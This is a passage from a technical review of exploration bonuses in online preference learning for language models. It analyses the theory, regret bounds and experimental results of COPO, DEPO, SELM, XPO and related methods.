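Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that represents what is known before any data arrives. Suppose the noise in each observation has a variance of 1, and each weight starts with a normal distribution of variance 1/λ. Standard regression theory then gives V⁻¹ as the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The variance of the predicted reward for a new response is φᵀV⁻¹φ, and its standard deviation is the elliptical bonus:

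bonus = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

The name comes from the shape formed by all the vectors with the same bonus, which is an ellipse in two dimensions.

The tabular bonus is a special case. Give each possible response its own coordinate, so that its vector is 1 there and 0 everywhere else (a one-hot vector). Each occurrence of a response adds 1 to its own entry on the diagonal of V, and no two responses share an entry. After N occurrences the entry is N + λ, so

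√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) = 1/√(N + λ)

Bai and colleagues use this result to justify the count bonus in COPO. They state it for a whole policy, equating the elliptical bonus of the policy's average feature vector with the average of its count bonuses. The two are equal for a single response, but for a policy the average count bonus is an upper limit on the elliptical bonus. For example, if a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 unseen responses and λ is 1, the elliptical bonus is 0.1 and the average count bonus is 1.

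When responses share features, evidence about one reduces the uncertainty about another. Take λ = 1 and a response with features (1, 0) that has appeared nine times. V then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bonus for another response, with features (0.8, 0.6), is

√(0.8²/10 + 0.6²/1) = √(0.064 + 0.36) ≈ 0.65

The familiar response at (1, 0) gets a bonus of √(1/10), or about 0.32, and a response at (0, 1), which has no features in common with it, gets a bonus of 1. More visits to (1, 0) can't lower the bonus at (0.8, 0.6) below 0.6, because they add no information about the second feature. A single visit to (0.8, 0.6) would lower its bonus to about 0.55.

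Lobel and colleagues show that if the coin-flipping network is a single linear layer with one coin, its expected squared output is φᵀ(Σφᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹φ. This is the square of the elliptical bonus with λ set to zero. A deeper network can also learn new combinations of the features, but then the formula no longer holds exactly.

A preference comparison only reveals a difference in reward. DEPO, the method that Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore builds V from differences between the feature vectors of paired responses. DEPO updates V⁻¹ directly after each new comparison, without inverting the matrix again. V gives a comparison the same weight whether labellers mostly agree or split evenly, although a pair on which they agree 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much information about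 the reward gap as an evenly split pair.

An elliptical counter can also run out of new directions. If 60,000 vectors of length 1 were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, each direction would have the equivalent of about 117 visits. With λ = 1, any response whose vector has length 1 would then get a bonus of about 0.09, even if it expressed a new idea.

### How the features decide what is new

Neither formula specifies where the features come from. Recent methods take them from a language model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token. COPO's counter passes the last hidden state of a fixed language model through a small network with layers of 32 and 20 units. DEPO averages the final-layer states over all the tokens of the response (mean pooling).

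In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025), mean pooling needed fewer than half as many samples as using the state at the last or second-to-last token, possibly because those states mostly reflect how a response ends. But an average can hide a small, important change. If altering one word in a 200-token response changed only that token's vector, the average would move by 1/200 of that change. In practice, the vectors of later tokens change too, so the average moves more, but the shift may still be small.

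The features can therefore make the bonus too high for old content or too low for new content. Suppose nine copies of a correct answer have features (1, 0). A paraphrase in a different format might have features (0.8, 0.6) and get a bonus of 0.65, even though its content is old. A false answer that differs only in the dose of a medicine might have features (0.995, 0.1) and get a bonus of 0.33, hardly more than the 0.32 for another exact copy. A reward model that uses the same features would probably give the true and false answers similar scores, and the low bonus would make the loop less likely to collect the label that would reveal the mistake.

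Length can look like novelty as well. Bai and colleagues suspect that their bonus encouraged longer answers because these differed from earlier ones.

A developer also has to choose between freezing the network and continuing to train it. Freezing it keeps old and new vectors comparable, while further training can change the vector for the same text. In the earlier example, a response that had appeared nine times at (1, 0) would get a bonus of 1 if an update moved it to (0, 1), unless the system recomputed all the old vectors. But a frozen network can't reflect distinctions that the policy has learned since it was frozen.

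Hidden states usually have thousands of dimensions, so most of these methods shrink them with a random projection, which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of random combinations of them. DEPO projects to 512 dimensions and uses the same projection throughout, because V would otherwise mix incompatible coordinates. It also subtracts each prompt's average response vector, which removes what the responses to that prompt have in common.

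### Tests of learned novelty on language models

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the elliptical score without training. For most tasks, a model wrote 6,400 answers to each question. The method picked one at random, then repeatedly picked the answer with the highest score relative to those already chosen. They measured how many answers a checker had to examine before it found a correct one. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the method was over 50% more efficient than random selection on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming problems and an arithmetic puzzle.

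The benefit depended on the quality of the representation. The strongest models almost always gained, while weak ones, such as a model with half a billion parameters, gained nothing or did worse. The method also didn't help when answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the high temperature produced incoherent answers that looked novel but were seldom correct.

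They then added the score to the reward during reinforcement learning. The policy wrote eight responses to each problem, and each response earned 1 point if it was correct, plus up to 0.01 for novelty. The novelty score was φᵀV⁻¹φ, with V built from the eight responses. If we set λ = 1 and ignore the subtraction of the average vector, seven identical responses would each score 1/8, and an eighth whose vector pointed in an unrelated direction would score 1/2.

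On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model was as likely to find a correct answer in 80 attempts as the conventionally trained model was in 256. But V started again with every batch, so the score measured variety within a group and did not count responses across batches. A response that the policy had written in every earlier batch could still receive a high bonus if it differed from the other seven in its group. Tuyls and colleagues gave no bonus when all eight responses were wrong, because giving one hurt performance. This rule requires a reliable way to check correctness, which a preference loop usually lacks.

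Two later methods vary this design. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers the same score as an optional bonus for tasks without an automatic check, and projects the vectors to 256 dimensions. *ExTra* (2026) compares each response with stored vectors of up to six recent correct responses to the same prompt, using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. This measures how much responses differ but does not count how often similar ones have appeared. For example, the cosine similarity between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 whether (1, 0) has appeared once or nine times.

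*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses coin flips to count the steps of a solution. It attaches a coin-flipping network to a separate copy of the language model and estimates 1/N at every token. The method adds up these estimates before taking the square root, so a hundred tokens with 1/N = 1 earn a bonus of 10, whereas adding up their individual bonuses would give 100. It keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and discards isolated ones. In mathematics tasks without a code tool, it also excludes any Python code the model writes, because irrelevant code would otherwise earn a bonus. The paper reports better results than strong baselines in mathematics and database queries, but the need for these filters suggests that novelty alone is a poor guide to what is worth exploring.

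*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* tests the counts themselves most directly. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a solution in steps, trying several continuations at each step and using visit counts to decide which to pursue. The method replaces those counts with pseudo-counts from a linear coin-flipping layer on the policy's hidden states. In one example, two branches that made the same substitution in different words received similar pseudo-counts, and a branch that took a different approach received a separate one.

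With the trained policy held fixed, switching from ordinary counts to pseudo-counts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.71 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. The comparison may have favoured pseudo-counts because the policies had trained with them. Seeking novelty is also less risky in mathematics, because a checker rejects new but wrong answers, whereas a preference loop may have only the reward model to judge them.

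## How is a count bonus added to preference learning, and what did it achieve?

A pseudo-count affects what a language model learns only if it is part of the training objective. COPO adds a count bonus as a separate term beside the DPO loss, while DEPO puts an elliptical bonus for pairs of responses inside a sigmoid function. Both start from the same argument for optimism, but the bonus influences training much more in COPO.

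### From a confidence set to an optimistic reward

Bai and colleagues start from the linear reward behind the elliptical bonus, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y). They assume that every feature vector φ has a length of at most 1 and that θ has a length of at most B. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons gives an estimate θ̂, but many other values of θ would fit almost as well. The confidence set collects those values:

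(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ ξ²

Here V is λI plus the sum of (φ_w − φ_l)(φ_w − φ_l)ᵀ over all comparisons, where φ_w belongs to the preferred response and φ_l to the rejected one. The set is narrow in directions that many comparisons have tested and wide in the others. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ if

ξ = C · √[(d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²], with γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B))

where d is the number of features and C is an unspecified constant. The factor 1/γ is about 5 when B is 1 and about 150 when B is 5. It grows quickly because near-unanimous labels reveal little about the size of a large reward gap.

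The optimistic step gives each policy the benefit of the doubt. Let φ̄ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no θ in the set gives the policy an average reward above

θ̂ᵀφ̄ + ξ · √(φ̄ᵀV⁻¹φ̄)

The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is the exploration bonus. Training maximises their sum minus the usual KL penalty.

If the confidence set contains the true weights, every policy's optimistic value is at least as high as its true value. Training picks the policy with the highest optimistic value, so that policy's true value falls short of the best policy's by no more than the gap between its own optimistic and true values. This gap is at most twice the policy's bonus. The chosen policy is therefore close to optimal unless its bonus is large, in which case comparisons of its responses should shrink the bonus.

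Regret is the total shortfall over T rounds. For rounds of one comparison each, Bai and colleagues derive the bound

Regret(T) ≤ C₁ · √T · √[(d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²] · √[d · log(1 + 4T/(dλ))]

The total shortfall grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round falls roughly as 1/√T. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on the average over 10,000 rounds is about a tenth of the bound over 100 rounds.

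### Does the argument justify a count?

To turn the confidence term into a count, Bai and colleagues replace it with the policy's average count bonus, which in general is only an upper bound on it. Suppose a policy produces two prompt-response pairs with probability 1/2 each, and their values of N + λ are 4 and 100. The confidence term is

√(0.5²/4 + 0.5²/100) ≈ 0.255

but the average count bonus is

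0.5/√4 + 0.5/√100 = 0.30

The count bonus remains optimistic, but the regret argument applies to the smaller quantity. This calculation and the next two are not in the COPO paper.

Another problem is that the count formula treats each response as a separate observation, while V is built from differences between responses. If λ = 1 and labellers have compared two responses with each other 100 times, the count formula gives each response a bonus of 1/√101, or about 0.10. With the V that these comparisons produce, each response has a bonus of 0.71, and only the bonus for the difference between them falls to 0.10. This is because the comparisons show which of the two is better and by how much, but not how good either is relative to a third response.

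The proof of the regret bound has the same weakness. It sums the bonuses of the policies' average feature vectors using a lemma that applies when each measured vector is also added to V, but the loop adds differences between feature vectors. For example, suppose a policy always splits evenly between two responses, and labellers compare those two in every round. With λ = 4, the value in the theorem, the policy's bonus stays at 0.354 however long the loop runs. Over 10,000 rounds these bonuses sum to about 3,500, while the proof limits the sum to about 580. The published proof therefore does not establish the bound, although this example does not show that COPO's regret grows faster than √T.

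### One round of COPO

COPO replaces the first part of the optimistic objective with the DPO loss and the second with a count bonus:

maximise −L_DPO + α · E[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)]

The average covers the round's prompts and the policy's responses to them. The coefficient α replaces ξ, and developers choose it by trial. With λ at 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a response with a pseudo-count of 1 gets about ten times the bonus of one with a pseudo-count of 100.

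The gradient of the bonus raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its bonus. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, an equal bonus for every response would have no effect on average, so only differences in the bonus matter. COPO takes its samples from the reference model, so the gradient also contains the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This ratio is an ordinary importance weight, which corrects for sampling from an older policy and adds no extra preference for highly rewarded responses. Bai and colleagues instead interpret it as steering exploration towards responses with a high implicit reward.

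Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to each prompt in a new portion of the UltraFeedback dataset.
2. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks this response against the two that the dataset already contains. The loop keeps the best and the worst of the three as a labelled pair.
3. The coin-flipping network trains for one pass over the policy's responses.
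4. The policy trains for one pass on the COPO objective while the counter stays frozen, and Bai and colleagues make the result the reference model for the next round.

The implicit reward and the counter therefore change in every round. PairRM supplies all the labels and never changes.

This procedure departs from the theory in several details. The policy generates responses at a temperature of zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. This makes it deterministic within a round, and Bai and colleagues describe a deterministic policy as incapable of exploring. New kinds of responses can therefore appear only when training changes the policy between rounds.

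The loop also discards whichever response PairRM ranks second. If that is the policy's own response, the counter still records it, so the response's bonus falls even though the policy has learned nothing from the ranking.

Another difficulty is that the policy answers each prompt in the dataset only once, so the counter can't compare a new response with earlier responses to the same prompt. Its pseudo-counts reflect similarities between answers to different prompts. The network's input is a hidden state that depends on both the prompt and the response, so a high bonus may partly indicate an unusual prompt, which the policy can't influence.

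### What did COPO achieve?

Bai and colleagues ran three rounds with two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 60,000 UltraFeedback examples. They compared COPO with online DPO and SELM. Online DPO runs the same loop without a bonus. SELM, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, uses the policy's own probabilities instead of a counter.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model judges each answer against a reference answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations out of 10. After three rounds the results were:

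| Model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Online DPO | 22.19% | 19.88% | 1,717 | 7.46 |
| Zephyr | SELM | 24.25% | 21.05% | 1,694 | 7.61 |
| Zephyr | COPO | 26.91% | 23.60% | 1,739 | 7.79 |
| Llama-3 | Online DPO | 33.17% | 32.18% | 1,930 | 8.18 |
| Llama-3 | SELM | 34.67% | 34.78% | 1,948 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3 | COPO | 35.54% | 32.94% | 1,930 | 8.32 |

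COPO has the best length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench score for both models, but on Llama-3 its raw win rate is 1.84 points below SELM's and fell slightly between the second and third rounds. In the third round on Zephyr, COPO's answers grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters and its raw win rate rose by about a point, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 27.21% to 26.91%. The headline gain for Zephyr, from 22.19% to 27.21%, is measured from online DPO's third round to COPO's second.

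The table has no error bars. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.7 points if we treat each judgement as a win or a loss. The error in the difference between two methods is probably smaller because both answer the same prompts, but COPO's lead of 0.87 points over SELM on Llama-3 could still be due to chance.

### Did the gains come from exploration?

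An exploration bonus should help by bringing better responses into the training data, and this takes at least one round. In the first round, the starting model writes the responses before any bonus has changed it, so COPO and online DPO should train on the same comparisons. If exploration is responsible for COPO's lead, the lead should start small and then widen. These are COPO's leads over online DPO in length-controlled win rate, in percentage points:

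| Experiment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, all data | 5.90 | 5.09 | 4.72 |
| Llama-3, all data | 2.79 | 0.39 | 2.37 |
| Llama-3, 20% of the data | 1.72 | 2.13 | 3.64 |

With all the data, the lead is largest in the first round for both models. Better data can't explain that early lead, because the policy hasn't collected any data yet. The bonus might still help by changing how the policy trains on that round's comparisons.

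Another explanation is that COPO used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, while the baselines updated every parameter. The SELM results also match the gains in the original SELM paper to two decimal places, which suggests that Bai and colleagues copied them instead of running SELM again.

Varying α gives a fairer test because every run uses COPO's own training setup. On Llama-3, the length-controlled win rates were:

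| Round | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.89% | 33.68% | 33.70% |
| 2 | 33.18% | 34.30% | 34.61% |
| 3 | 33.76% | 35.54% | 34.82% |

Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered COPO's first-round score by only 0.79 points, leaving it 2 points above online DPO. Much of COPO's first-round lead may therefore come from LoRA or another difference in training. By the third round, the gap between the two α settings had grown to 1.78 points, which is closer to what exploration would produce. A LoRA run with α = 0 would separate the effects, but the paper does not include one.

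Bai and colleagues also plotted the average bonus during training. With a large α, the policy collected unfamiliar responses in the first two rounds, but the bonus dropped in the third. They attribute the drop to the policy settling into a local optimum. With a small α, the policy explored more gradually. They suggest adjusting α automatically during training.

The experiment with 20% of the data gives the best evidence for exploration, though each method was run only once. COPO finished at 31.80%, against 29.25% for SELM and 28.16% for online DPO, and its lead grew in every round. This is consistent with the bonus helping most when the original dataset covers few kinds of responses.

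### Other tests of COPO

On six academic benchmarks, the methods scored similarly with Llama-3, averaging between 64.8% and 65.2% after three rounds. With Zephyr, COPO averaged 59.9%, SELM 58.9% and online DPO 58.4%. COPO's largest lead over online DPO with Zephyr was on school mathematics problems, where online DPO fell from 47.2% at the start to 43.2% and COPO ended at 47.0%. LoRA may have helped here too, since it changes the original model less.

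The count bonus also improved results with KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each response instead of a comparison. It raised the third-round win rate from 35.90% to 37.10%. As in the main experiment, the gain was largest in the first round, at 2.13 points, and smallest in the third.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to explore. With five responses per prompt, it raised online DPO from 33.17% to 34.12% on Llama-3. This is still below COPO's 35.54%, and best-of-n sampling requires more computation than the count bonus.

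Changing the labeller raised scores more than changing the bonus did. When ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, replaced PairRM as the labeller, COPO's score rose from 35.54% to 41.78% and SELM's from 34.67% to 39.21%. COPO's lead over SELM grew from 0.9 to 2.6 points. Bai and colleagues suggest that COPO collects a wider range of responses and so benefits more from a labeller that can judge them accurately.

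They also tested D2PO, which trains its own labeller during the loop. It reached 22.03%, almost the same as the 22.19% for online DPO with PairRM. This experiment had no count bonus, so it does not show how a counter and a changing reward model work together. The experiment's description gives Llama-3 as the base model, but the online DPO results are those reported elsewhere for Zephyr, so it is unclear which model D2PO used.

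All these experiments use one fixed set of prompts. For future work, Bai and colleagues propose changing the prompts during training, which would extend exploration to new prompts as well as new answers.

### DEPO: a bonus for pairs

In DEPO, Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty about the difference between two responses, which avoids the mismatch in COPO's theory. The two methods differ in several other ways:

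| | COPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the bonus measures | How rare one response is | How poorly past comparisons cover the difference between two responses |
| Record of past data | A network that trains on each round's responses | A matrix that accumulates every comparison |
| Comparisons in the DPO loss | The current round's | All rounds' |
| Effect on the gradient | Multiplies it by the bonus | Shifts the input of a sigmoid |
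| Reference model | Replaced after every round | Fixed |
| Source of preference labels | Fixed | Fixed |

For a pair with features ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), DEPO computes a confidence radius

b = w · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

where V sums ψψᵀ over all past comparisons, plus λI. In the theory, the width w is large enough for the true reward gap to lie within b of the estimated gap with high probability. The estimated gap is the difference between the two implicit rewards, so an optimistic estimate of the probability that y beats y′ is

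σ(β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β · log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] + b)

DEPO adds α times the average of this probability to the DPO objective. The average requires new samples from the policy, which take time to generate. Zhang and colleagues therefore use stored pairs and a simpler expression:

σ(β · log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] + b)

In the definition, raising the probability of y′ lowers the bonus, but in the simpler expression, at least as printed, it increases the bonus. By default the current policy generates both responses, so this term raises the probability of one of them, whichever one the labeller preferred.

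The theoretical width w is also hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues set w to a constant (0.02 in the main experiments) divided by the median of √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) over stored comparisons. A typical pair then has b ≈ 0.02 in every round, whereas in the theory b shrinks as evidence accumulates and exploration fades. The rescaled b only measures how uncertain a pair is relative to others.

### How much does DEPO's uncertainty affect training?

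Write z for the policy's part of the expression, β · log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]. The radius b depends on fixed features and past comparisons, so it does not change as the policy's parameters change. The gradient is therefore

∇σ(z + b) = σ′(z + b) · ∇z

Uncertainty can change only the weight σ′(z + b). This weight peaks at 0.25 when z + b = 0 and falls on either side, so raising b strengthens the push towards a response only while z + b is below zero. Above zero, it weakens the push:

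| z | Weight with b = 0 | Weight with b = 0.02 | Weight with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.197 |
| −0.5 | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.235 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.105 |

When the policy still matches the reference model, z is zero, and any uncertainty slightly weakens the push. Greater uncertainty helps mainly with responses that training has already made less probable than under the reference model. It can counteract a decline in their probability that rests on little evidence, which is one of the problems Zhang and colleagues designed DEPO to address.

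At the scale used in the experiments, the effect is tiny. The median radius, b = 0.02, changes the weight by at most about 2%, whatever the value of z, and half of the stored pairs are at or below that median. A pair with ten times the median uncertainty has b = 0.2, which can change the weight by up to about 22%. In COPO, by comparison, reducing the pseudo-count from 100 to 1 multiplies the weight by ten.

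### Is DEPO's regret bound tighter?

Zhang and colleagues bound preference regret, which in each round is the probability that the best policy's answer would beat the sampling policy's answer, minus the same probability for the current policy's answer. They assume a linear reward and a finite set of candidate reward functions. The exploration term of their bound grows as d√T, multiplied by a factor exponential in the largest possible length of θ.

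They also give a version for diverse data, which they describe as potentially tighter. The diversity condition requires each new comparison to add, on average, at least g of squared variation in every direction of the feature space. The exploration part then grows as

√d · (√(T/g) + 1/g²)

with the same exponential factor. The aim is a bound that adapts to the task, with a larger g making exploration easier.

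However, the assumptions limit how large g can be. Each ψ has a length of at most 1, so its squared length can't contribute more than 1/d to every one of the d directions, which means g ≤ 1/d. The term √(dT/g) is then at least d√T, so the version for diverse data is never better than the ordinary one, apart from constants and logarithms. The experiments use 512 dimensions, so g is at most about 0.002, and the additional 1/g² term dominates until T exceeds roughly 134 million comparisons.

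### What did DEPO achieve?

The main experiment ran three rounds with a Llama-3 model of 8 billion parameters. A fixed reward model of the same size supplied the labels. Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with online DPO and with XPO and POPO, two earlier methods that add exploration bonuses to DPO. Besides AlpacaEval 2.0, they calculated win rates with the training labeller as judge, on held-out prompts like those in training and on the AlpacaEval prompts:

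| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Held-out prompts, training labeller | AlpacaEval prompts, training labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 72.5 ± 0.66 | 91.2 ± 0.47 |
| XPO | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 72.9 ± 0.57 | 91.6 ± 0.35 |
| POPO | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 73.2 ± 0.54 | 92.4 ± 0.67 |
| DEPO | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 74.1 ± 0.53 | 92.8 ± 0.39 |

DEPO leads in all three columns, with a large advantage over online DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0. The comparison with POPO is more informative about the uncertainty estimate, because POPO's bonus has the same sigmoid form without b. DEPO leads POPO by 1.43 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by less than a point in the other columns, where the ranges overlap. The paper does not state whether the ranges are standard deviations or standard errors, or how many runs they summarise.

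The results on other benchmarks were close. DEPO scored 78.39% on school mathematics problems and XPO scored 78.41%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DEPO ended at 32.50%, about where the starting model was, while the other methods ended lower. Every method's score fell in the second round. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration temporarily led the policies into uncertain regions, but exploration is unlikely to be the main cause, because online DPO has no exploration bonus and fell the most, from 32.84% to 30.76%.

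Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage directly, by checking how evenly the pair features were spread over the 512 dimensions. They first calculated the effective dimension, which is 512 if variation is equal in every direction and 1 if it all lies along one line. They report an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for online DPO. They also calculated how much of the variation lay in the ten directions with the most variation, which was 59% for DEPO and 69% for online DPO.

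Both measures favour DEPO, but the reported values are inconsistent. If ten directions hold 59% of the variation, the paper's formula limits the effective dimension to about 29 out of 512, or less than 6%. At least one measure must differ from its stated definition, so the table is weak evidence that DEPO collected more varied comparisons.

### How sensitive are DEPO's results to its settings?

The exploration weight α had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues set it to √T, the value in their theorem, and also tried other multiples. These are the results on the held-out prompts, with online DPO from the main experiment for comparison:

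| Setting | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 72.5% | −2.36 |
| DEPO, α = √T/10 | 72.2% | −3.89 |
| DEPO, α = √T | 74.1% | −1.94 |
| DEPO, α = 2√T | 72.4% | −3.54 |

The average reward at √T/10 is much worse than online DPO's, although a bonus that small should give results close to those with no bonus. Either the runs vary by more than the reported ranges, or the training setups differed in some other way. DEPO's lead also depends on choosing α well, since doubling α put DEPO slightly behind online DPO.

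The other settings mattered less, or there is less evidence about them. Of three values for the typical size of b (0.01, 0.02 and 0.1), 0.02 gave the best overall trend. When β varied between 0.01 and 0.1, with α adjusted to keep their product constant, the final win rate on the AlpacaEval prompts stayed between 92.1% and 92.8%.

The source of the responses made a clearer difference. When the current policy wrote both responses in each pair, the final win rate was 92.5% and the average reward was 0.21. When the previous round's policy wrote one and the original model wrote the other, the win rate was 91.7% and the average reward was −2.63. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two responses from the current policy are closer in quality, so comparing them is harder and more informative.

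They also applied DEPO to programming, using a 7-billion-parameter coding model and problems from LiveCodeBench. The policy wrote two programs for each problem, and the program that passed more tests became the preferred response. On separate test problems, the share solved at the first attempt was:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Online DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
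| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO's lead of about 4 points on the easy and medium problems is larger than its lead over POPO in the main experiment, although the programming results have no error ranges. Test results are also a more direct measure of quality than a reward model's score. The programming experiment is the only one in either paper whose preference labels do not come from a learned model.

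## Do exploration bonuses really lead the model to unfamiliar responses?

COPO and DEPO keep a record of past responses to decide what is new. SELM, XPO and VPO instead build the bonus from the policy's own probabilities, which training computes anyway, and all three add nearly the same term to the DPO loss. Whether this term favours unfamiliar responses is much less obvious than it is with a count, and Li and colleagues argue that the usual theoretical justification for the term fails.

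### An optimistic reward with no fixed zero

Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, an optimistic learner prefers the one that promises the most to the best policy, so it minimises

L_BT(r) − κ · max_π J(π, r)

L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, J is the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty, and κ sets the strength of the optimism.

The maximum is exactly β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference model's responses. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt adds 5 to β log Z(x), but changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Training can therefore raise the bonus without limit while learning nothing. The objective is meaningful only if another rule fixes the zero point of the rewards, and the three methods use slightly different rules.

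In SELM, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward of the reference model's responses. A shift then raises both terms equally and cancels. With the implicit reward in place of r, β log Z(x) is zero and only the subtracted part survives, so training minimises

L_DPO + αβ · E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_ref

The bonus equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it rewards moving away from the reference model. Training therefore lowers the probability of responses that the reference model writes, with the aim of replacing them with better ones. In the implementation, α absorbs β, and y is the response that the previous round's policy wrote for that prompt.

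Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) derive the same term differently in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They treat each token as a step in a reinforcement-learning problem and show that the best policy's log-probabilities contain an accurate model of the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Their method, XPO, minimises the DPO loss plus α times the sum of log π(ỹ|x) over past comparisons, where ỹ is the second response in each pair, drawn from the reference model.

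VPO, from Cen and colleagues, requires the reward to average zero over the responses of a chosen calibration policy. For the implicit reward, this makes β log Z(x) equal to −β times the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those responses, so raising the bonus makes those responses less probable. According to Li and colleagues, VPO in practice takes this average over the responses that the labeller rejected.

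### Where does the lost probability go?

Lowering the probability of familiar responses must raise that of others, but not necessarily unfamiliar ones. Suppose that each response has its own adjustable score, and that the policy turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating and rescaling. One small training step on SELM's exact bonus then changes the score of a response in proportion to

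π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x)

The bonus amplifies changes that training on the labels has already started, and does little to lead the model to unfamiliar responses. The policy and the reference are identical at the start of a round, so the bonus has no effect then. Once the DPO loss has raised a response's probability above its reference value, the bonus raises it further, and it lowers the probability of responses that have started to fall. If both models give a response a one-in-a-million chance, the push it gets from the bonus is at most a millionth.

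Real training differs from this calculation in two ways. First, SELM uses one sampled response per prompt. The bonus lowers that response's score and raises the others' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, which mostly helps responses the policy already favours. Second, responses in a language model share parameters, so lowering one response's score can raise the scores of quite different responses in ways that are hard to predict.

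Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem that the bonus makes responses with low implicit reward less likely. The theorem concerns the policy that minimises the implicit reward under a KL constraint, but their proof shows that this policy is always the reference model, whichever parameters define the reward. The theorem therefore only restates that the bonus lowers the probability of the reference model's responses.

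The experiments are more encouraging, because the advantage mostly appeared after the first round, as exploration would predict. These are the leads over online DPO in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points:

| Method and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr | −0.01 | −0.28 | 2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3 | 0.20 | −0.38 | 1.50 |
| XPO, Llama-3 | −1.13 | 0.97 | 2.02 |

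COPO's lead, by contrast, was largest in the first round when it trained on all the data. But the leads here are small, and Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs of the same method with different random seeds. For Llama-3, Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.0001. Their Zephyr model behaved very much like online DPO at that value, so it is unclear how much of the 1.50 points the bonus produced.

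More direct evidence comes from held-out UltraFeedback responses, which were not sampled from the policy. After the first round on Zephyr, SELM gave both the preferred and the rejected responses higher implicit rewards than online DPO did, so some probability had moved towards text that the policy would not normally write.

### Does the theory fail, as Li and colleagues argue?

Li and colleagues start from the uncorrected bonus, β log Z(x), and rewrite it in terms of the policy. The implicit reward makes Z(x) equal to 1, so the bonus is zero and training reduces to ordinary DPO. They conclude that the existing theory can't produce optimism under the usual KL penalty.

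They find that the bonus does worse with other penalties. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two policies. Under that penalty, the rewritten bonus is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the reference model's responses. This is highest when the policy equals the reference, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards what the reference model already writes. They prove a similar result for a broad family of divergences.

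The argument is right about the uncorrected bonus, but the zero depends on one way of fixing the reward's zero point. SELM's published objective instead fixes it by including the subtraction, and Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the subtracted term remains. They object to VPO because rejected responses do not have an average reward of zero. This objection seems weak, because a suitable shift in the rewards for each prompt can make the average zero for any set of responses. The stronger objection is that the rejected responses change from round to round, so the zero point changes too.

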